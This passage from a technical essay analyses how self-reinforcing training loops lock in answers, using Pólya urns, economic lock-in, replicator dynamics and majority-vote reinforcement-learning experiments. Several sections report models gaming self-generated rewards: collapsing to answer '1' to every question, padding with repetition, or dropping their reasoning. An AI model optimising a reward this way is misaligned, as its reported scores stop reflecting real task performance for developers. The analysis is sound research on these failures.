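- At γ = 2, either colour can win. In a large urn, black almost certainly wins if it starts above about 45.5%, and almost certainly loses if it starts below that.

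Stronger reinforcement therefore doesn't help the better colour win. Among these three cases, the better colour is certain to take over only when reinforcement is exactly linear. This suggests that in a self-selection loop, a correct answer that starts well behind may still lose even if the scorer rates correct answers modestly higher.

These theorems describe limiting behaviour, which can take far longer to appear than any real run lasts. If the colours have different weight functions, a colour can take all but finitely many draws only if its own sum is finite, as *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) restates. An urn with weight k² for red and 1,000k for black must therefore end with a red monopoly. But if each colour starts with one ball, the number of black balls will typically grow to hundreds of digits before red takes over.

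### A learner that reinforces whatever it draws

Rubin's criterion applies directly to a simple learner that adds a positive constant c to an answer's logit each time it samples that answer. Every answer earns the same reward, so the learner has no information about which one is correct. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so k draws multiply an answer's weight by e^(ck). The sum of e^(−ck) over k is a convergent geometric series, so the learner always ends up giving only one answer, however small c is.

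The winner is usually settled well before the policy looks concentrated. Suppose two answers start with equal logits and c = 0.1. Once one of them is five draws ahead, its chance of being drawn next is 62%, but its chance of winning permanently is already 94%. At ten draws ahead, these chances are 73% and 99.9%. The calculation treats the lead as a random walk in which the leader becomes more likely to win each draw as its lead grows.

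In the worked example, A had probability 0.40 and the correct answer B had 0.35. If only these two compete, A starts at 53%. Under neutral drift, A would eventually win 53% of the time, but the same calculation shows that it wins about 66% of the time in this learner.

Giving the correct answer a larger reward helps only if that answer has not fallen too far behind. Suppose the learner adds 0.12 to the correct answer's logit each time it is drawn and 0.10 to a wrong answer's. After 400 draws of the correct answer and 600 of the wrong one, the correct answer's logit has risen by 48 and the wrong answer's by 60, and the correct answer is almost certain never to be drawn again. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that, in general, with exponential weights and large counts, the option with the largest product of step size and number of draws wins. A constant factor in the weight, such as a higher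 starting logit, no longer affects the result.

A real policy gradient, by contrast, leaves the logits unchanged on average when all rewards are equal. Without a baseline, it raises the sampled answer's logit by the step size times the reward, but it also lowers each answer's logit by that same amount times its current probability. If A has a 40% probability and the step size times the reward is 0.1, sampling A raises its logit by 0.06, and sampling B or C lowers it by 0.04. A's average change is therefore 0.40 × 0.06 − 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.

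The average change is also zero for B and C. Individual updates still move the policy at random, but the leader has no systematic advantage. In the simplified learner, by contrast, the average increases per draw are 0.04 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.025 for C, so the leading answer's lead grows on average.

A baseline can remove the random movement too, since GRPO leaves the policy unchanged when every sample in a group earns the same reward. The monopoly in the simplified learner is therefore not evidence that GRPO collapses whenever it reinforces its own samples. Under GRPO, only unequal rewards can systematically push the policy towards the leading answer, and a majority vote creates unequal rewards by rewarding the answer that is already ahead.

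Training in batches is another difference. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) points out that Rubin's construction fails if a step adds more or fewer than one ball. The simplified learner still ends in a monopoly with batches of a fixed size, but the proof is different. The leading answer's chance of winning all the remaining draws never falls below some fixed positive number, so in an endless run one answer must eventually start winning every draw.

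### Lock-in in economics

The term "lock-in" comes from economics, where W. Brian Arthur used it to explain how one technology can drive out another. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he argued that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, random events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily efficient.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), a working paper that preceded the article, sets out the model. Half of the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology's payoff rises with its number of previous adopters. At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. If one technology gets far enough ahead, even people who naturally prefer the other do better by joining the majority,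 so everyone makes the same choice from then on.

Suppose a natural preference is worth five units and each earlier adopter adds one. The market then locks in when either technology leads by six, which takes 36 adoptions on average. The order of arrival decides which technology wins. If payoffs fall with adoption instead, people switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market ends up evenly split.

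Arthur also noted that small taxes or subsidies cannot reverse the outcome after lock-in, because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. The working paper's examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the victory of petrol over steam in cars. Arthur's barrier makes lock-in more abrupt than in an urn with γ above 1, where a trailing colour always has some chance of winning the next draw. In both models, small early events can determine the long-run result.

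The main objection is that lock-in need not be inefficient. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, point out that an early choice can persist without doing harm, or can turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have recognised a better alternative and had a feasible way to reach it.

Liebowitz and Margolis apply this test to a numerical example from Arthur's 1989 article. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from B, and so chooses A. That makes A more attractive to later adopters, who choose it too. With 100 earlier adopters, A's payoff is 20, but B's would have been 34 with the same number. They reply that people who expected so many adopters would choose B from the start, and that an owner of B could subsidise early adopters and recover the cost later. They also say the example works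 only because B's payoff grows faster than A's, which they see no general reason to expect.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the historical cases of lock-in. Arthur's working paper mentions reports that typists were 35% faster on the rival Dvorak keyboard, but they trace most such claims to Dvorak's own writings and to a US Navy study that he supervised. The Betamax videotape format had a two-year head start but lost to VHS, which offered longer recording times. They conclude that claims of harmful lock-in in private markets have no empirical support. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of well-known cases, but their argument does show that a model that allows lock-in is not evidence that lock-in has happened.

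Most of the remedies Liebowitz and Margolis propose do not exist inside a self-selection loop. A sampled answer has no owner who could profit from promoting it, and each update depends on current scores rather than on a forecast of where training will end. They are also less confident that lock-in corrects itself outside markets, where nobody can profit from selling a better alternative. In a training run, the developer has to intervene. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, lock-in on a wrong answer is an avoidable loss if the developer could have used an affordable outside check, and bad luck if no such check existed.

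## Replicator dynamics as the average course of training

The urn theorems don't carry over directly to a training run, because its steps don't shrink the way an urn's do. But small random updates have an average direction, and following it from the starting policy traces a smooth path. For a self-selection loop, this path is described by the replicator equation from evolutionary biology.

### From random updates to a smooth path

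Pemantle writes the change in an urn's shares at step n as 1/n times the sum of an average part F(x), which depends only on the current shares x, and a random part with mean zero. Probabilists call processes of this form stochastic approximations, after a 1951 method for finding the root of a function from noisy measurements. Dropping the random part leaves the differential equation dx/dt = F(x). Each step advances t by 1/n, so t is roughly the logarithm of the number of balls.

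Each training step counts as η units of time, where η is the step size, so one unit of time takes 1/η steps. Over that unit, the average parts of the updates add up to a change that barely depends on η. The random parts partly cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to √η. Making the step size 100 times smaller therefore keeps the run about ten times closer to the smooth path, but it takes 100 times as many steps to cover the same time.

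### The replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, modelled a population of animals in which each individual uses one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. If the users of strategy i multiply at rate f_i, their share p_i of the population changes at the rate

p_i′ = p_i(f_i − f̄), where f̄ = Σ p_j f_j.

A strategy spreads if its fitness f_i is above the population average f̄ and declines if it is below. Fitness may depend on what the rest of the population does. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, trace the name "replicator equation" to 1983 and note that the equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and chemistry.

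Learning by trial and reward can follow the replicator equation, even though nothing reproduces inside a language model. Suppose a learner draws option i with probability p_i, receives a payoff f_i between 0 and 1, and moves p_i a fraction θf_i of the way to 1, shrinking the other probabilities in proportion. Option i gains θf_i(1 − p_i) when it is drawn and loses θf_j·p_i when another option j is drawn. Weighting these changes by their probabilities gives an average change in p_i of θp_i(f_i − f̄), where f̄ is the average payoff across all options, weighted by their probabilities. This is the replicator equation with step size θ.

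In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a learning model of this kind, taken from psychology, converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit. In a working-paper version, they show that when the conditions for this result aren't met, a second effect called probability matching also appears.

The steps also have to be small. Taylor and Jonker give a game in which a mixed population is stable in continuous time but becomes unstable when generations are discrete, because each generation overshoots the equilibrium.

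### When fitness is fixed

An answer key gives each answer a fitness that doesn't depend on the policy. The replicator equation then has the exact solution

p_i(t) = p_i(0)·e^(f_i·t) / Σ p_j(0)·e^(f_j·t).

In the running example, the correct answer B starts at 0.35, behind A at 0.40. If B has fitness 1 and the others have fitness 0, the odds of B grow by a factor of e in each unit of time, and B reaches 0.95 after 3.6 units. If B had started at one in a million, it would have needed about 17 units. The fittest answer eventually wins from any positive start, though a lower start delays it, but an answer that starts at zero stays at zero.

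Two equally fit answers keep their original ratio, so under this equation an outside check would not make one valid solution crowd out another.

The solution also explains the factor e^(1/β) that He and colleagues found when a model is trained to completion on one round's majority answer. This training has the same effect as running the replicator equation for time 1/β with that answer's fitness fixed at 1.

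### When fitness is agreement

Under a pure agreement reward, the fitness of an answer is its own probability. The average fitness is then the sum of the squared probabilities, and the equation becomes

p_i′ = p_i(p_i − Σ p_j²).

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse this reward as a coordination game in which two players each draw an answer from the same policy and both score 1 if the answers match.

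In the running example, the sum of squares is 0.345. A's probability therefore changes at a rate of 0.40 × 0.055 = +0.022, B's at 0.35 × 0.005 = +0.00175 and C's at 0.25 × (−0.095) = −0.02375. A and B both gain at first, but as A grows, the sum of squares also grows and soon exceeds B's probability. B peaks at about 0.351, when A is at about 0.417, and then declines towards zero.

B's rise is too small to notice here, but it can be large when many rare answers share the remaining probability. If A starts at 0.10, B at 0.09 and 81 other answers at 0.01 each, B climbs to about 0.20 before it declines. If B is correct, pass@1 more than doubles and then falls to zero, even though the reward rule stays the same. Early gains in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that a loop will converge on the right answer.

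Every policy that puts all its probability on one answer is stable under this reward. If nearly every sample says A, another A almost always finds a match, while a B almost never does. Hofbauer and Sigmund review the general result that a population recovers from small disturbances when everyone in it uses the single best reply to everyone else. A mixture of answers can also be an equilibrium, but only if all the answers in it have equal probability, and any small lead one answer gains then grows.

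The initial plurality answer always wins, because log(p_i/p_j) grows at the rate p_i − p_j for any two answers i and j. The ranking of the answers never changes, and the separatrix consists of the policies in which the top answers are tied. Hwang and Hwang prove more generally that a training rule that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking, so it cannot correct a wrong plurality.

The average reward, meanwhile, keeps rising. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe games in which both players always receive the same payoff, where the replicator equation always increases the average payoff. In the running example, the reward on a developer's chart would climb from 0.345 towards 1 while pass@1 fell from 0.35 towards 0.

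With only two answers, the equation reduces to p′ = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), the same expression as for the urn that adds the majority colour of three draws. In both cases, p takes 4.6 units of time to go from 60% to 95%. For the urn, that means growing a hundredfold, while a training run that follows the equation with a step size of 0.1 needs only 46 steps.

A majority vote over a very large group gives A a fitness of 1 and the others 0, exactly as an answer key would if A were correct. A then starts to rise at a rate of 0.24 instead of 0.022, and B falls from the beginning.

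### What the ordinary gradient changes

Policy-gradient training adjusts an answer's logit mostly when that answer is sampled, so rare answers receive little adjustment. On average, the logit of answer i changes at the rate p_i(f_i − f̄). *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that this resembles the replicator equation but does not match it exactly, because the replicator equation gives this rate for the answer's probability, not its logit.

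The replicator equation results from the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than by how much it changes the parameters. This removes the factor p_i, so each logit changes at the rate f_i − f̄.

In the running example, the ordinary gradient changes the logits of A, B and C at rates of +0.022, +0.00175 and −0.02375. After the softmax, their probabilities change at rates of about +0.0074, −0.0006 and −0.0068. B's logit rises, but more slowly than the probability-weighted average of the three, so B's probability falls from the start.

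A still wins. For the agreement reward with an exploration term in the loss, Hwang and Hwang prove that both gradients have the same resting points and that the same ones are stable under both. The gradients differ most in speed. The table shows how long A takes to reach various probabilities under the agreement reward, where one unit of time is ten steps at a step size of 0.1.

| Probability of A | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient |
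|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.80 | 6.2 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 8.1 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 89 |
| 0.999 | 12 | 690 |

When one answer's probability p is close to 1, the natural gradient shrinks the gap 1 − p by a constant factor in each unit of time. The ordinary gradient slows down, because the other answers rarely come up and their logits hardly move. With two answers, p′ = 2p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1), so near p = 1 the gap shrinks at a rate of about twice its square and falls only like 1/(2t).

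The same factor makes lock-in harder to undo. Suppose there are two possible answers, the probability of the correct one has fallen to 0.01, and the developer switches to grading with an answer key. The natural gradient brings that probability back to 0.50 in 4.6 units of time, whereas the ordinary gradient takes 54.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this slow recovery in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* with a coin-matching game. The learner scored by matching an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. They measured regret, the learner's shortfall from the best single choice in hindsight. Regret stayed nearly constant as games got longer for Hedge, an algorithm that matches the replicator equation in continuous time. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds for the ordinary softmax gradient, and in direct proportion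 to that number after they added a useless third option.

Even with a perfect answer key, the ordinary gradient favours the more common of two correct answers. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and a wrong answer starts with 0.60. Both correct answers earn the same reward, but the common one gets more frequent updates. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.05, the common correct answer has risen to about 0.87 and the rarer one has fallen to about 0.08, even though it was always rewarded. The replicator equation would have kept their ratio at three to one, giving 0.71 and 0.24.

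When two solutions earn the same reward, the more common one ends up with all the probability in the limit. This follows from an identity in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. If v_i is e raised to minus the logit of answer i, then v_i changes at the same rate for all answers with the same reward. The difference between the two solutions' v values therefore stays constant while both values fall, so their ratio grows.

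High variance helps explain why the natural gradient isn't the default. To estimate its update to a rare answer's logit from samples, the learner has to divide by the answer's probability, so an answer with probability 0.01 produces an update 100 times larger on the few occasions when it appears. In the ordinary gradient, this division cancels against the factor p_i. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that replicator-style updates have higher variance as a result.

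### How quickly a majority vote converges

He and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for majority-vote training on one problem, with one update per round. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The same answer wins the vote in every round.
- That answer's probability rises in every round.

It concludes that the answer's probability converges to 1 geometrically, with the gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. Here β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current policy.

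Much of the conclusion follows from the first assumption. If the vote always goes to the same answer, that answer is in effect an answer key, and the proof only has to show that the policy learns it. The researchers justify the assumption with the law of large numbers, since a large enough sample reveals the policy's most probable answer. They add that groups of eight are reasonably stable in practice. But in the running example, a vote among eight samples goes to A only 47% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 1,024 samples, the figure is about 97%.

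The second assumption is too weak for the result, because a probability could rise in every round from 0.40 and never pass 0.60. The proof in the appendix instead uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the policy that training to completion on that round's reward would produce. Convergence is then geometric, but the factor is e^(−1/β) only if every update covers the whole distance.

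A single step of the ordinary gradient does not meet the stronger condition. With two answers, a step size of 0.1 and β = 1, a step covers 2.7% of the distance when the leader is at 0.90 and 0.3% when it is at 0.99. The fraction tends to zero, and the gap falls like 1/t. Changing β does not affect the step, because the penalty for leaving the current policy has zero gradient there. For groups of eight, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the final approach about three times faster, but the gap still falls like 1/t.

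By the same theorem, the texts that reach the winning answer keep their original proportions in the final policy. This holds for the replicator equation but not for the ordinary gradient, which favours the more common of two equally rewarded outputs.

In experiments by He and colleagues, convergence nevertheless looks more geometric than the simple flow predicts. They trained a model on each of four problems separately for 50 steps, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 6.6% and 15.1% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. Between steps 20 and 35, the gap to 100% shrank by a factor of 3.7 to 6.1, depending on the problem. Between steps 35 and 50, it shrank by a factor of 2.9 to 7.3. Under the 1/t law, the second factor would have been about 2 at most.

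The extra speed could come from an optimiser that enlarges small gradients, as Adam does, or from the network's shared parameters, since texts that give the same answer have much in common. The last measurements are also rough, because a gap of 0.2% is two samples out of 1,024. The results on four problems are good evidence that a policy concentrates when its majority is stable, but the geometric rate for single gradient steps has only been observed, not proved.

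### Ties and shared parameters

Under the average flow, every starting policy has a definite winner, even one with 0.3501 on A and 0.3500 on B. In a real run, the first few groups can easily move such a policy across the separatrix, after which the average direction favours the other answer. The flow therefore does not reliably predict which answer will gain the lead when the two are nearly tied, though it does describe how that lead grows.

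Like the urn, the flow treats each problem separately, so it leaves out any effect that training on one problem has on the others. A second experiment by He and colleagues suggests that this effect can be large. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, used those initial votes to fix the rewards, and made 1,024 updates with a batch size of one, or about one update per problem. If the problems were independent, a single update on each would hardly have changed the model's answers. Instead, the majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. Hwang and Hwang saw the effect more directly when they trained a model on 64 multiple-choice questions at once and it ended up giving the same letter for most of them.

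## Experiments that reward agreement with the model's own majority

In experiments since 2025, majority-vote training has raised accuracy well above the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer was right before training. In longer runs, accuracy has fallen close to zero. If each problem behaved like a separate urn, training with large groups would instead make the model settle on its initially most frequent answer to every problem, and its final accuracy would equal that share.

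### Two voting algorithms

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), trains a model on the same problems it will later be tested on, but without the answers. It follows the majority-vote loop described earlier, except that it trains on only some of the responses used to choose the label. The model writes 64 responses to a problem, the most common answer among them becomes the label, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the responses.

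Because the test sets are small, Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, and ten through the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark.

Shafayat and colleagues call their version self-rewarded training. It uses all 32 responses for both the vote and the update, and it usually trains on problems that aren't in the test. If the training program can't extract an answer from a response, that response doesn't count in the vote. The baseline for each response is the average reward of the other 31. The method doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, and it adds a small penalty to discourage large changes from the starting model.

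### Why voting can help at first

Voting works when the correct samples agree and the wrong ones are spread over many different answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.30 and each of 70 wrong answers with probability 0.01. A vote among 32 samples is then almost always right, so training on the vote can raise pass@1 from 0.30 towards 1.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The winning answer may differ from the model's most probable answer, but more samples make this less likely. Or the most probable answer may itself be wrong, in which case more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. For example, if there are only two answers and the correct one has probability 0.40, a vote among nine samples is wrong 73% of the time, and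 a vote among 65 about 95% of the time.

The early gains are large. In the experiments of Zuo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 7.9% to 24.0% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, from a different family, rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. There were exceptions, such as Mistral-Nemo, which fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

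These gains are surprising on AIME, where only 37% of the 7-billion-parameter model's initial majority votes were right. Yet Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the majority label was wrong, the model's other wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match it and correctly received a reward of zero. The paper calls this a "lucky hit".

But training can favour a wrong answer even when most rewards are correct. Suppose 10 of 64 responses agree on a wrong answer, 5 give the correct one, and the other 49 all differ. The vote picks the wrong answer, yet 49 of the 64 rewards, or 77%, are correct. Every positive reward goes to a wrong response. By the update rule for separate logits, the correct answer's logit also falls five times as much as that of each scattered answer, because the correct answer came up five times as often. Lucky hits alone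 therefore can't explain why the model improved on problems where the vote was wrong.

Some of the early improvement probably comes from the model finishing its responses rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but 36.3% on the middle one, which would be odd if difficulty were the main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

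*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites earlier findings that Qwen models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. A gain after voting is therefore weaker evidence that the vote itself helped in a Qwen model than in a Llama model.

### Above the starting majority

He and colleagues made a comparison that directly tests the separate-urn prediction. Before test-time reinforcement learning, a vote among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time on a set of competition problems. After the training, single samples were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%.

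If each problem were a separate urn, training could raise single-sample accuracy at most to the accuracy of the starting vote. Chance in the early votes could change the winning answer on a few problems, but those changes would have to consistently favour correct answers to produce a gain of 17 points. Updates on some problems must therefore have improved the answers to others.

### The peak and the fall

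Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, rewarding agreement with the majority answer roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy. With two of the training sets, it also matched the peak accuracy from training with an answer key.

The third set was DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. Accuracy rose at about the same rate as in training with an answer key, then peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy with the answer key. Then the average self-assigned reward jumped, the model moved sharply away from its starting point, and accuracy collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was answering "1" to every question, with a few unrelated tokens around it.

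Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or 37% to 55% of the dataset. If the program went through the data without repeats, the decline began before the model had trained on any problem twice. Separate urns could not explain such an early decline, especially on test problems that the model never trained on.

Shafayat and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that a model earns the maximum reward if it gives the same response to every problem. A model that consistently answers each problem correctly also earns the maximum, so the explanation also depends on their suggestion that one stock answer is easier to learn than the mathematics. They found that training stayed stable when the labels came from the frozen starting model, which suggests that the collapse depends on the votes changing along with the model.

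The vote also ignores everything except the final answer, so it gives the model no reason to keep the preceding text sensible.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced both the early gains and the later fall. They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint from runs that later collapsed. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions.

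| Model | Before training | Best with majority votes | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.9% |

Rewarding majority answers produced 75% to 83% of the gain from training with an answer key, but only because the run was stopped before accuracy fell. Ye and colleagues found that as accuracy fell, the model gave fewer different answers in each batch, until it gave the same answer across whole batches.

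*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports similar collapse in Phi-4-mini-instruct, so the problem is not confined to Qwen models. Shafayat and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base, the largest model in these collapse tests. It collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on the easier MATH problems.

### Five rewards and four settings

He et al. tested whether a better reward or better tuning could prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that need no answer key, and tuned each separately.

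| Reward | What earns a high reward | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most frequent answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty per token, on average | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the chosen tokens | Repetition |
| Probability | A high product of the chosen tokens' probabilities | Very short responses |

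For majority voting, they varied four settings one at a time:

- **Temperature.** Sampling at 0.6 or 0.8 made the labels unstable. A temperature of 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak, so 1.0 was the best compromise.
- **Mini-batch size.** The model answered 64 problems at a time. One update on all 64 was the most stable choice. Splitting them into 64 successive updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used samples and votes from a model that had already changed.
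- **Penalty for leaving the starting policy.** A weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.
- **Samples per problem.** Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220. Runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data.

The last result is what we would expect from the urn model. A larger group of samples identifies the model's leading answer more reliably, so successive updates reinforce the same answer more often and the loop converges faster, whether or not that answer is correct.

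He et al. then combined the most stable settings and kept training. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning affects when collapse happens but doesn't prevent it.

The evidence supports that conclusion well for majority voting on this model, but less well for self-generated rewards in general. Self-certainty, for example, stayed stable at every sample count tested, though it brought little improvement. A run that hasn't collapsed by its last step may collapse later, but the experiment doesn't show that it will.

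### Short responses and repetition

The other rewards fail for reasons that counting final answers would not reveal. The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores about 0.35 and a 100-token response scores about 0.00003. The model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning.

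The urn model can explain this failure if each colour represents a whole text rather than an answer. A text's probability is also the chance that another sample will be identical to it, so rewarding probability means rewarding agreement on exact wording. The most probable text is often short, even when most of the model's samples are long, so reinforcing it shortens the responses.

The entropy rewards average over tokens to avoid the bias against length, but repetition raises the average. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each. Its average log-probability is −0.223. If the model then adds 400 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.053, although the response is no more accurate.

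A rich-get-richer model explains this less well. The repetitive text may be very rare at first, and it earns a high reward because its tokens are predictable, not because the model writes it often. It overtakes more common text because it scores better, much as a rare correct answer can when an answer key determines the reward.

### When collapse arrives

Models vary widely in how long they take to collapse, and He and colleagues propose using this time as a measurement. Their Model Collapse Step is the step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key.

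This threshold marks a very advanced collapse. When wrong answers are scattered, most lose the vote and correctly receive a reward of zero, so reward accuracy stays high. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if the model gives the same wrong answer in nearly all its attempts at nearly every problem.

The measurement is meant to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. He and colleagues compared seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Those that took longer to collapse under majority voting generally gained more on AIME 2024 from one pass of training with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. This makes sense if the collapse step and the gains both depend on how often the starting model's favoured answers are correct.

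Updating on one problem at a time sped up collapse and so reduced the compute needed for the test. Testing all seven models this way took about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with an answer key. In this faster version, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. Only seven models were tested, and they fell into two well-separated groups, so the method may be better at telling strong candidates from weak ones than at ranking similar models.

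He and colleagues describe the test as needing no answer key, but calculating reward accuracy, as they define it, requires one, even though the training doesn't. A developer without answers would have to use a substitute, such as the point at which nearly all samples agree, but a model that had converged on correct answers could also reach that point.

Larger models do not appear to collapse later. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter one. He et al. suggest that larger models fit noisy rewards faster, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

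### Training on one problem at a time

The urn's main prediction is more accurate when the model trains on a single problem. In the 25-problem test by He and colleagues, each run made 100 passes over one problem, with eight samples per pass. Correctness changed in three cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

In both cases that improved, the highest-rewarded of the eight samples was usually correct even though the preferred response was wrong. This can happen because the researchers identified the preferred response by choosing the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely answer. Some of the three changes may therefore be consistent with the urn after all. However, a switch from one wrong answer to another would not have counted as a change.

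The sample is also small. With 3 changes in 25 problems, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 31%. Because the reward was trajectory-level entropy, the experiment tests amplification in general rather than majority voting specifically.

The four-problem experiment described earlier did use votes, and the leading answer never changed. But each vote had 1,024 samples, so chance had little effect on which answer won. The two experiments support the prediction for problems trained alone, but neither tested it rigorously for nearly tied answers.

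### Help from problems with wrong answers

In the transfer experiment by He and colleagues, training on six mostly wrong problems corrected two others. This is harder to explain if each problem is a separate urn. However, those two were the same problems that had gone from wrong to right in the 25-problem test. The model's highest-rewarded samples on them were already mostly correct, so a general increase in confidence could have been enough to fix them. Two problems chosen at random might not have improved.

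A larger experiment by He et al. gives better evidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on only 32 DAPO problems, chosen because the starting model's most common answer among 64 samples was wrong and made up more than 40% of them. After 100 steps, the most common answer to every training problem was wrong and the model's samples were nearly unanimous, as the urn model predicts. But accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved.

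Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 256 problems per step, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on an answer key, and measured how each problem's update affected the others. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

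A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own problem, so wrong votes matter mainly if they push the model in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found that they don't, at least early in training. Correct votes tend to reinforce each other across problems, while wrong votes point in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. To a first approximation, the combined update from the first batch still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of the 76 problems where the majority was wrong.

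The effect also appeared on problems outside the training data. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those majority answers were right, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong.

This result conflicts with the view that voting can only amplify what a model already prefers on each problem. It is consistent with the single-problem tests, because when a model trains on one problem, that problem supplies the whole update. It is also consistent with the 32 wrong votes that hardened, because the model trained repeatedly on the same few problems, so the error on each had time to build up.

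Training on votes improved accuracy less than training on an answer key, even though errors in the votes can cancel out. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while 20 steps with the answer key raised it to 84.5%. Doubling the number of problems per step did not close a similar gap earlier in training, so noise within each batch does not fully explain the difference.

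Whether errors cancel also depends on their type. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the answer-key rewards at random, and the expected update kept its direction. When they reversed the same share based on response length, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. A stock answer such as "1" is also an error that many problems share, so larger batches would not remove its effect once it starts winning votes.

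Wilson and colleagues did not follow their run into that stage. Over the nine steps they tracked, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the correct part of the updates. Their 20 steps covered 5,120 problems, while accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked at 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and settings differ, but the two results could come from earlier and later stages of the same process.

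## How chance decides which of two close answers wins

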